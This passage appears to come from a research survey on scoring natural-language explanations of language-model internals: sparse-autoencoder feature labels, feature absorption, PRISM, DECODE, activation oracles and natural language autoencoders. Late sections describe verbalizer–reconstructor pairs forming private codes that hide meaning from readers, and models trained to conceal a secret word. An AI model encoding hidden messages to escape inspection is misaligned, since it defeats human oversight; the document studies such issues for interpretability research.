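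| Evidence behind the description | Llama 3.1 8B, input | Llama 3.1 8B, output | GPT-2 small, input | GPT-2 small, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 56.4 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three, given to one explainer | 62.7 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| All three descriptions joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

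For GPT-2, descriptions based on examples did no better than guessing on the output test. However, the advantage of output-based descriptions is small in these two cases and larger for some other features in the study. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy.

Like detection on random text, the output test can pass an imprecise description, because the judge compares the feature's effect only with the effects of two random features. If a feature makes the model write angrily, "emotions" would probably do as well as "anger", because the text from the two random features is unlikely to be emotional. A stricter version would steer with similar features instead, just as detection can use close negatives.

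Paulo and colleagues use a different measure, intervention scoring. It asks how much more probable a description becomes, in a language model's estimate, after the model reads text written under the intervention:

S = average of [log p(description | text with the intervention) − log p(description | text without it)]

They compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by the average change in the model's next-token probabilities (Kullback–Leibler divergence). A strong enough intervention makes a model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe but reveal little about its normal behavior. As a check, they scored random descriptions and the features of an untrained autoencoder, and both scored lower than real descriptions of trained features.

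In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Many features that are hard to describe by their triggers are easy to describe by their effects, so a low fuzzing score is a poor reason to discard a feature as uninterpretable. Each feature had a separate description for each test, so the correlation doesn't show that a good description of the triggers tends to be wrong about the effect.

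Output-based descriptions can reveal triggers that a search of existing text would miss. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which had not fired on any text in the available dataset. Using prompts built from the descriptions and from the tokens each feature promotes, they activated 62 percent of the features from the residual stream (the running total that the layers add to) and 9 percent of those from the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only the start-of-text marker and one promoted token. Only 12 percent of the activated features responded to any of the 150 sentences written from the descriptions, so the promoted tokens were more useful than the descriptions for finding triggers.

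Steering shows that forcing up a unit's activity can produce an effect, but the model may not normally depend on the unit for that effect. To test for dependence, researchers switch the unit off and see whether the effect disappears. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera runs such tests on pairs of prompts and limits the share of false discoveries across a large set of features. This limit matters because autoencoders have so many features. Without it, if a researcher tested 10,000 features with no effect at the usual 5 percent error rate, about 500 would appear to have one.

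## Explanations at the wrong grain

The tests described so far compare an explanation with a unit's activity on a collection of inputs. They cannot distinguish two explanations that make the same predictions on those inputs, even if the explanations describe different things. For the pet unit, the label "pet" and the list "dog, cat, puppy, kitten, hamster" usually make the same predictions. If they differ on one in 100 of the passages on which the unit fires, and almost never on other passages, a test with 20 firing passages has about an 82 percent chance of including no passage on which they differ. With 100 firing passages, the chance is still 37 percent. When a test includes no such passage, every measure gives both labels the same score.

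A much larger sample would separate the labels, but only by a small margin, because the list is correct for about 99 percent of the firing passages. The gap could be far wider on other kinds of text. On a recipe website, most sentences containing "dog" are about hot dogs, so the list would nearly always be wrong. In a vet's notes, where animals often appear by name, the list would miss many of the passages where the unit fires.

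Grain also affects whether a unit counts as having one meaning. The pet unit has one meaning if "pet" is on the list of possible concepts, but several if the list contains only "dog", "cat" and "hamster". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) therefore argues that researchers must state a level of detail before they can check whether a unit represents one concept. Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real language model, so in practice the answer also depends on the text, the explainer and the scorer.

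### Yablo's pigeon

Philosophers have a similar problem in deciding how specific a cause should be. In a well-known example by Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things is shown a scarlet target, and it pecks. The right explanation seems to be that the target was red. "Because it was scarlet" seems too specific, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red, and "because it was colored" is too general, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target.

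In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo calls this condition proportionality and defines it in terms of screening off. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. Red screens off scarlet because the pigeon would also have pecked at another shade of red, such as crimson. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself and is not screened off by any more general version.

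The same reasoning applies to the pet unit and the sentence "Her hamster sleeps on the stove". The unit still fires if we change "her hamster" to "her cat", which is a pet but not a hamster, so the explanation "hamster" is too specific. It stops firing if we change "her hamster" to "a wild rat", which is an animal but not a pet, so "animal" is too general. These conclusions don't depend on how often hamsters or wild rats appear in a test set.

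The word list is neither more specific nor more general than "pet", so it needs a slightly different test, such as the earlier sentences about a hot dog and about Rex at the vet. The unit responds to the meaning if it fires only on the sentence about Rex, and to the word if it fires only on the one about the hot dog. The close negatives from the previous section can supply sentences like these.

Sober and Shapiro, in *Against proportionality*, raise a standard objection to strict proportionality. Suppose a quantity Y equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, it seems true that this caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. Strict proportionality would make that statement false. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, replies that proportionality is a matter of degree and not a condition for truth. A causal claim can be false because it asserts a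 dependence that doesn't exist, as in "the pigeon pecks at any color", or it can omit a dependence that does exist, as in "it pecked because the target was scarlet".

This reply suits the scoring of labels. A label that is too broad is partly false, and one that is too narrow omits something, so a scorer can measure how much of each fault a label has instead of passing or failing it. The two faults also mislead readers differently. "Animal" leads to wrong predictions about bears, whereas "hamster" is correct but incomplete, and misleads only a reader who takes it to mean "only hamsters".

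### Words, meanings and context

An explainer can mistake a spelling pattern for a meaning, as in the label about buffers for the feature that fires on "buffet" and "Buffy". Parkhamchuk and Payne describe the opposite mistake in a study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. One feature responds to nouns related to television, but its label was about the word "on". Another fires on tokens that end in "u", but it was labeled as detecting "short substrings". Parkhamchuk and Payne also note that current models struggle to recognize patterns of letters from a handful of examples.

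The person or model that grades a label can make the same kind of mistake, marking a correct label wrong by reading a label about meaning as one about vocabulary. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), experts inspected features and their labels. One expert first rejected the label "missing" because few of the feature's passages seemed to match it, but accepted it after finding phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words.

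A label can also name the right word but leave out the context. One feature in the study by Parkhamchuk and Payne appeared to be about "video", but it responded to recorded evidence, and sentences about music videos did not activate it. "Video" is too broad a label for this feature, but naming a narrower kind of video would not fix it, because the missing condition is the video's purpose in the passage. A score can show that such a label has low precision, but someone has to read the failures to see what kind of condition is missing.

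### Several meanings in one unit

Most methods produce one label per unit, even for neurons that fire in unrelated contexts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that produces five labels per unit. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent by the unit's average activity and groups them by meaning into five clusters. A language model then labels each cluster from its 20 most active excerpts. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier OpenAI work had marked as possibly having a single meaning, got labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

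The researchers scored labels by adapting the AUC test of Kopf and colleagues, using generated text instead of generated pictures. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL neurons. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Labels | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's labels | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM's labels for other neurons, assigned at random | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 | 0.64 |

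Much of the difference between 0.85 and 0.64 that the paper emphasizes comes from having five attempts. The best of five labels written for other neurons does as well as OpenAI's one label for the right neuron. It is fairer to compare a single label with the average of the five, and the advantage then almost disappears. The best label still scores well above the best random one, so the method usually finds at least one real pattern. For SAE features, the best of five scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in a Gemma model, about the same as or slightly below labels made by the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

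Neither column shows whether the five labels together cover everything the unit responds to. For example, a neuron might fire on pets and tax forms but have the labels "dogs", "cats", "hamsters", "rabbits" and "parrots". Text written from each label would activate the neuron, so the best score and the average would both be perfect, even though no label covers tax forms.

The method also produces five clusters for every unit, even one with a single meaning. It estimates how many meanings a unit has from the similarity of the five labels. To check this estimate, one author labeled the clusters of six units without seeing the model's labels, and rated how varied each unit's clusters were. The ratings correlated highly with the automatic estimate, but six units and one rater are too few to establish much.

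A label such as "pets or tax forms" may look like a poor explanation even when accurate. The philosopher L. R. Franklin-Hall raised a similar worry about proportionality. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it or offers it food. If a more complete account is always better, the best explanation of a single peck would be that the pigeon saw red, or someone tickled it or offered it food.

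Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, answers that the longer version leaves out the useful fact that changing the color alone would have prevented this peck. However, Blanchard finds such a list perfectly appropriate when the question is why pigeons peck in general. A unit's label also answers a general question, so "pets or tax forms" is a legitimate label. But an explanation of why the unit fired on one sentence should mention only the pet or the tax form, whichever triggered it.

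### One concept in several units

An autoencoder can also divide one concept among several features, often harmlessly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes one feature that fires on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on tokens beginning with an uppercase "L". Each has a short, accurate label, and a researcher interested in the letter can use both.

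They also identified feature absorption, the more troublesome pattern mentioned earlier. One feature in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A second feature, which fires on "short" and its variants, carries the starts-with-S information for that word instead.

Two measurements support this. First, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a word's first letter from the model's activations. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's direction for S as the main S feature's direction is. But the "short" feature is about five times as active on "short" as the main feature is on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of information about the letter. Second, when the model had to name the word's first letter, switching off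 the "short" feature reduced its preference for S far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect.

Absorption happens because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time. The word "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can either use both the "short" feature and the general "starts with S" feature, or put the information about S into the "short" feature and leave the general one off. Both options reconstruct the activation equally well, but the second uses one feature fewer. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general one stopped firing whenever the specific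 one was present.

The label "starts with S" is too broad because it covers "short". The label "short" describes when the second feature fires but omits that the feature also represents the first letter. The general label may have many such exceptions, each limited to one word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger autoencoders and in those that use fewer features at a time. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token. Their experiments on language models all concern first letters, so they do not show how often absorption happens with concepts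 such as deception.

Kim and colleagues report a similar case in Gemma 2 9B. One feature fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. The expert thought the labels looked accurate when considering each feature separately, and noticed the arbitrary boundary only when comparing the two features' examples side by side.

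Zhang and Wang describe another variety, feature sharding, in which features with nearly the same direction fire in different contexts. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two fired together at only 7 of the 366 positions where at least one was active. Adding either direction to the model's activation at a position where both features were inactive had very similar effects on the output. Someone reading the labels "the" and "possessives" would not guess that the effects were so similar. This is a single example, but in Zhang and Wang's wider analysis, 21.5 percent of the feature pairs with similar directions fired at largely separate positions.

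### Labels that hold only for the strongest examples

Before language models began writing labels, researchers knew that a unit's strongest examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The sentences that most activated one neuron differed by dataset. Among Quora questions, they were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

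The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a unit's strongest examples or a random selection. For neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of strongest examples and 14 percent of the random sets. However, the patterns changed with the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Directions chosen at random produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

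Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences at the edge of a region in any direction therefore tend to resemble each other. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. A clear theme among a unit's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that theme. The researchers recommend checking several collections.

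Parkhamchuk and Payne saw a similar problem in SAE features, which researchers train to be easier to interpret than neurons like BERT's. The features' strongest examples often looked clean, but the weaker ones, more than 98 percent of the total, were much noisier.

Zhang and Wang developed a test that covers the whole range of activity. A language model reads a label and three passages, one each with low, medium and high activity, and ranks them by predicted activity. If a label identifies only the strongest passage, the model can still get the order right half the time by guessing the order of the other two. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the model ranked the passages correctly an average of 62 percent of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of activity, and 64 percent for the rest. Many labels therefore probably reveal little about differences among weaker examples.

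### What inspectors found

Parkhamchuk and Payne estimated how common such faults are by inspecting the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the labels using Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activity, fit in one or two short sentences, survive attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38 percent) did not meet this standard.

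| Main fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too specific or too broad | 7 |
| Describes the input, though the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

The 38 percent includes labels that were accurate but hard to read, so it is not an error rate in the usual sense. Only two labels were plainly wrong. The sample is also small, and even if the 50 features were chosen at random, the true share in this autoencoder could be anywhere from about 26 to 52 percent. The researchers judged the labels by their own standards, and a different standard for brevity or for effects on the output would change the total.

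*DECODE* covers many more features with much less inspection of each. Kim and colleagues built a visual tool for sorting all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B into five diagnoses. For each feature, the tool shows 20 passages spanning its range of activity, along with explanations from three language models and the scores of those explanations. Three researchers with interpretability experience each used the tool for about two hours. They gave final diagnoses to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

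| Diagnosis | Source of the fault, according to *DECODE* | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax: the label omits a surface pattern | Explainer | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context: the label omits a topic, domain or tone | Explainer | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide a concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder | 57 | 18 | 42 |
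| Noisy activation: the examples share no clear pattern | Autoencoder | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

In each expert's totals, roughly half the features are well explained and most of the others are noisy. The totals differ widely for the explainer's two faults. The number of features with missed syntax varies by a factor of 17, probably because the classifier had only three to six examples of that diagnosis from each expert.

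The classifier's individual diagnoses are much less reliable than the totals suggest. Kim and colleagues compared them with a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers had diagnosed with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five diagnoses so that rare ones count equally. The experts' decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the classifier, because the reference set contains only features that the experts had inspected, and the tool deliberately shows them ambiguous ones. Even so, the classifier's diagnosis of a single feature deserves little trust if no expert has examined that feature.

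Experts who inspected the features still caught many noisy ones that automatic scores missed. When the researchers replaced the experts with rules based only on scores, the rules recognized just 10 percent of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58 percent of them as well explained. The experts recognized between 67 and 87 percent, depending on the session. However, the rules were better than the experts at recognizing good labels.

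### Faults of the label and faults of the unit

If another short label would describe a feature much better, the explainer is at fault and the label needs a rewrite. For example, "short substrings" is a bad label for a feature that "tokens ending in u" describes accurately. Otherwise the feature itself is badly formed, and fixing it may require a different autoencoder. This is the case for an S feature that skips many unrelated words, because no short label gives its exact boundary.

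Showing that a feature has no good label is harder than showing that a better one exists. Kim and colleagues classify a feature as noisy when an expert can find no pattern in its 20 passages, and they attribute the problem to the autoencoder. But a feature with a clear effect on the output can have triggers with little apparent pattern, like the feature described earlier that fires on common function words and promotes "she" and "her". A feature with several meanings may also look noisy when its examples are mixed in one list. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds may need a category of their own. The 43 to 46 percent of features classified as noisy therefore probably include some that are orderly but need another kind of description.

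The tool also relies on agreement among three explainers, which can mislead in the same way. If all three see only input examples, they can all miss an effect on the output. A researcher who suspects a faulty feature should first cluster its examples, steer the model with it and compare it with features that have similar directions. If one of these reveals a pattern, the feature may need only a different label.

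### When no short sentence fits

Current scorers may penalize the obvious remedy, a more detailed label. Parkhamchuk and Payne had human experts label 27 features after testing prompts and steering the model. In detection, the experts' labels averaged 58 percent, compared with 85 percent for Delphi's. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 percent.

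Parkhamchuk and Payne take the low scores as weak evidence that the features limit how well any label can do. Their other explanation, that the scorer has trouble applying qualifications, seems at least as likely. On a test that measures the similarity between a label and the passages, with no scorer applying the label, the experts' labels got 86 percent and Delphi's got 87.5 percent. But that test is not sensitive to fine detail, and nobody directly measured the precision and recall of the experts' labels, so some of them may have been wrong.

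Scores also influence how labels develop. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model, but it rarely steered, because descriptions of effects don't raise detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it made 45 attempts at rewording the label and gained 2 percentage points. A structured label is therefore useful only if its structure counts toward the score.

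One way to do this is to grade the parts and the whole separately. Each part should have high precision, and the parts together should have high recall on real text from the unit's whole range of activity. If the label lists exceptions, a tester should check that the unit is inactive on them. In the example with five kinds of pet, every part would pass, but the whole label's low recall would show that it leaves out tax forms.

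The same measurements help decide when a label is long enough. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 sentences: all 700 that mention pets, all 290 that mention tax forms, and 10 with nothing obvious in common. The labels compare as follows.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pets" | 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| "pets or tax forms" | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| "pets or tax forms", plus a list of the other 10 sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 |

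The second part of the label is clearly worth its three extra words. The list of leftover sentences raises F1 by only 0.005 and would probably be useless on new text, since it records individual cases rather than a pattern. A tester can detect such padding by scoring the label on sentences the explainer has not seen.

Length matters because people have to read these labels. Five labels for each of the 131,000 features in the Gemma autoencoder mentioned earlier would make about 655,000 labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reduces the reading by grouping its labels into 50 broader themes, but the themes are too general to predict when any one unit fires. A long label can also be a sign that the explainer chose the wrong grain. Parkhamchuk and Payne found an 89-word label that listed days of the week and markers of time ranges, when a 14-word label about time information in formal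 event announcements was enough.

When a concept is split among several features, explaining the group can be better than adding exceptions to each label. Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on one feature, then on two, and so on, and count the concept as split if an added feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. For "starts with L", the second feature produced a clear improvement. A researcher can then give the pair one simple label and score it on their combined activity. This works less well for absorption, where the group might need a separate feature for every exception. In that case, it may be best to keep the short label, "starts with S", and list a few of the words the feature doesn't fire on in the warning suggested earlier.

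## Scoring passages that make many claims about one activation

A researcher can test a unit's label on thousands of inputs, but a description of a whole activation covers only one token of one text, so the precision and recall used for units don't apply to it. A single grade for the whole description can also hide which of its claims are true.

### Two tools that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations into the oracle's prompt next to a question, such as whether the original text expresses positive sentiment. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. An oracle's answer is fairly easy to score because it usually makes one claim. In one test, the researchers used models trained to hint at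 a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals.

However, the question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may simply guess yes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording of the questions shifted scores by about 10 percent in either direction.

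Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which the same researchers introduced in May 2026, receive no question. An NLA's two models both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes a description z, made up of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads z without seeing h and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ. It keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from.

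Training has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be considering at the end of each one. The verbalizer and reconstructor learn from these guesses, paired with the real activations. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Together they minimize the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations:

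L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers usually report this as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. The first stage of training typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. To keep the text in ordinary English, they rely on the first stage of training and a penalty for drifting from its style. They checked for hidden codes by translating descriptions into French, paraphrasing them and shuffling their passages. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the text.

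### One paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose the model under study has read "Our greyhound Rex limped into the surgery on Tuesday. The vet felt his left hind leg and". An NLA might describe the activation at the last word, "and", as "A pet owner's story about a visit to the vet. A Labrador named Max has hurt his leg. The vet says 'he'll need an X-ray'. A diagnosis comes next." This invented description makes seven claims.

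| Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about a visit to the vet | Theme | True |
| A pet owner is telling the story | Theme | True |
| The dog is a Labrador | Detail | False |
| The dog's name is Max | Detail | False |
| The dog has hurt his leg | Detail | True |
| The vet says "he'll need an X-ray" | Detail | False |
| A diagnosis comes next | Expectation | The passage cannot settle it |

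The last claim is about what the model predicts, so a researcher would have to test it another way, for example by letting the model continue the text. Three of the six claims that can be checked against the passage are true. The table below compares this description with a corrected version and a very vague one. The reconstruction scores are invented, but they follow a typical pattern.

| Description | Reconstruction score | True themes | True details | Share of checkable claims that are true |
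|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.84 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| With the right breed and name, and no quotation | 0.85 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| "The text mentions an animal" | 0.20 | 1 of 1 | None | 100% |

The reconstruction score is much lower for the vague description but barely differs between the first two. The share of true claims has the opposite weakness, because the vague description gets a perfect score. A reader who saw only the score of 0.84 might trust the name Max as much as the visit to the vet.

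Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, prove this for activations scaled to length 1, as NLAs use. If μ is the average of all the activations that a description z could refer to, the lowest loss that any reconstructor can achieve is

lowest loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

For example, suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average of the four directions is zero, so the lowest loss is 2. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the loss is still 2. Lek and colleagues designed a different reward that credits such information. In their experiments on three models, this reward kept much of the gain in useful content while limiting the growth in unsupported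 claims.

### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to split descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into individual claims, rate how specific each claim was and check it against the original text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names, and claims about quotations and similar details were true even less often.

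The researchers then ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token also appeared at earlier ones. Repeated claims were more likely to be true. Repetition is useful in practice because you can measure it without knowing which claims are true, but the ten descriptions are not independent. The same verbalizer produced all of them from similar activations, so it could repeat a mistake.

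They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim tended to increase the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. For the vet passage, deleting "Labrador" would therefore probably increase the error more than deleting a false claim about tax forms. These differences appear on average but are too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

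Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, although training might be expected to remove false claims if true ones help reconstruction more. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that the problem got worse. Their index, which combines the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing faults, rose with FVE in all three models, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

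Lek and colleagues also graded the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge compared every claim with the text that came before the activation and found that the text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. Yet a second judge, given only the descriptions, answered questions about the text's topic, sentiment, grammar and other properties with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

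Both results can hold because a reader can answer many such questions from the theme alone. To test whether the descriptions conveyed more than the theme, Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, the probability the judge gave the right answer was about two to three times as high, on average, after reading the matching description as after reading the other one. Later, it was about three to eleven times as high. The descriptions therefore gained some specific information even as their claims became less reliable.

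The figure of 76 to 93 percent can include correct claims, because "unsupported" covers anything the earlier text does not state or imply. In the couplet about the carrot, the description correctly mentioned a rabbit before the word had appeared. This test would probably mark that claim as unsupported, along with "a diagnosis comes next." The test works well for catching invented names and quotations, but it can penalize the claims about a model's plans that make NLAs interesting.

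### Flipping one claim at a time

Deleting a claim also shortens the description, and the change in length alone could affect the reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) avoids this by flipping each claim to a false alternative and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. In the vet passage, for example, a flip might move the injury from the dog's leg to its ear. A claim is grounded if flipping it makes the reconstruction less accurate by more than a chosen threshold.

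Dingeto measures accuracy by the cosine between the real and rebuilt activations, after subtracting the average activation from both, and adjusts the score so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ordinary web text, the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. This score can be converted to an FVE if the real and rebuilt activations lie equally far from the average. FVE is then 2 × cosine − 1, so a cosine of 0.84 corresponds to an FVE of about 0.68.

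A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions. Very few were grounded at any threshold.

| Required fall in the score | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

The edits need careful checking. One model Dingeto tried made valid flips only 68 percent of the time, often rewriting nearby text as well, and this made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The model used for the final results made valid flips 99 percent of the time.

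Dingeto treats the figure of about 2 percent as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In one check, Dingeto appended candidate topics to descriptions and ranked the topics by the score. This recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Repetition may also hide some grounded claims. If a description mentions the leg three times, flipping one mention leaves two others for the reconstructor to use.

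Gist and specifics can also be compared without using flips. Dingeto trained probes to read information directly from the activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6 percent of the time and the gist of the text about 18 percent. Averaging activations over the whole text raised the figure for gist to about 50 percent. Many details therefore seem to be missing from the activation, or at least hard to read from it. If a dog's breed is missing, a verbalizer that names the breed has to guess.

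Dingeto also altered whole descriptions. Paraphrasing kept 89 percent of the score, while masking the content words kept only 4 percent. This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the meaning of a description and not some code in its phrasing. But masking content words removes both the gist and the details, so the flips are better evidence that most details contribute little.

### A grounded claim can be false

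Grounding measures whether the reconstructor uses a claim, not whether the claim is true. Dingeto showed this with small models trained on made-up stories, where every fact is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her as at a market with a mirror, and its description still scored 0.94. Changing either "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction worse, so those false claims were grounded, while her name was correct but ungrounded.

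The most likely explanation is that the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, in which "mirror" stood for something other than a mirror. All five standard training runs produced such codes. Dingeto then scored the descriptions with a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from between 53 and 89 percent with the original reconstructor to between 8 and 23 percent with the new one, while true claims stayed grounded. Researchers who use grounding as evidence should therefore measure it with a separate reconstructor.

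The tests on released NLAs found little sign of private codes, so most of their false details are probably guesses. To address both problems, Dingeto proposes training the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. After this training, new NLAs reported those facts correctly almost every time in the made-up stories. In Pythia-160M, a small real model, 44 percent of the words the NLA reported were correct, up from 6 percent.

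### Identifying an activation without describing it

Two papers from October 2026 argue that reconstruction rewards the wrong skill. To rebuild an activation, a description has to distinguish it from other activations, but the description's claims don't all have to be true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and the test picked the description whose result was closest to the real activation. It picked the real description in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives were eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the alternatives were instead copies of the real description with one claim changed, for example from trademark law to copyright law, it picked the real one only 60.2 percent of the time. Chance is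 50 percent, and the 95 percent interval runs from 47 to 73 percent.

The reconstruction depended more on the passage's wording than on whether its claims were true. Changing one claim increased the angle between the real and rebuilt activations by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The experiment treats the NLA's original description as true, which is a serious weakness. Lek and colleagues examined Anthropic's released NLA for the same model and classed 93 percent of its claims as unsupported or contradicted. Many of the changes may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case even a perfect test of truth would not favor the original. The result supports the view that reconstruction is a poor test of single claims, but it can't measure how poor. It also covers only claims about the conversation,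 not claims about what the model plans or intends.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports more direct evidence from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that started from entirely implausible descriptions instead of Claude's sensible guesses. After training, it reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as ordinary NLAs, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. An NLA can therefore have a high FVE even when its descriptions are almost entirely wrong. Much of the plausibility of ordinary NLAs' descriptions seems to come from the guesses they start from.

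Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, extend the argument to claims about what an activation does. They imagine a state described as firing on words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The part about softening bad news gives the state a purpose. Replacing that purpose with a false one would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

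Experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show that claims about plans can be used to change a model's output, as well as to identify an activation. They took the description of the activation in the couplet, replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout, and changed related words to match. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended its rhyme with "mouse" or a word that fits it, such as "house". In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description made the model choose odd numbers more often when its instructions rewarded even ones.

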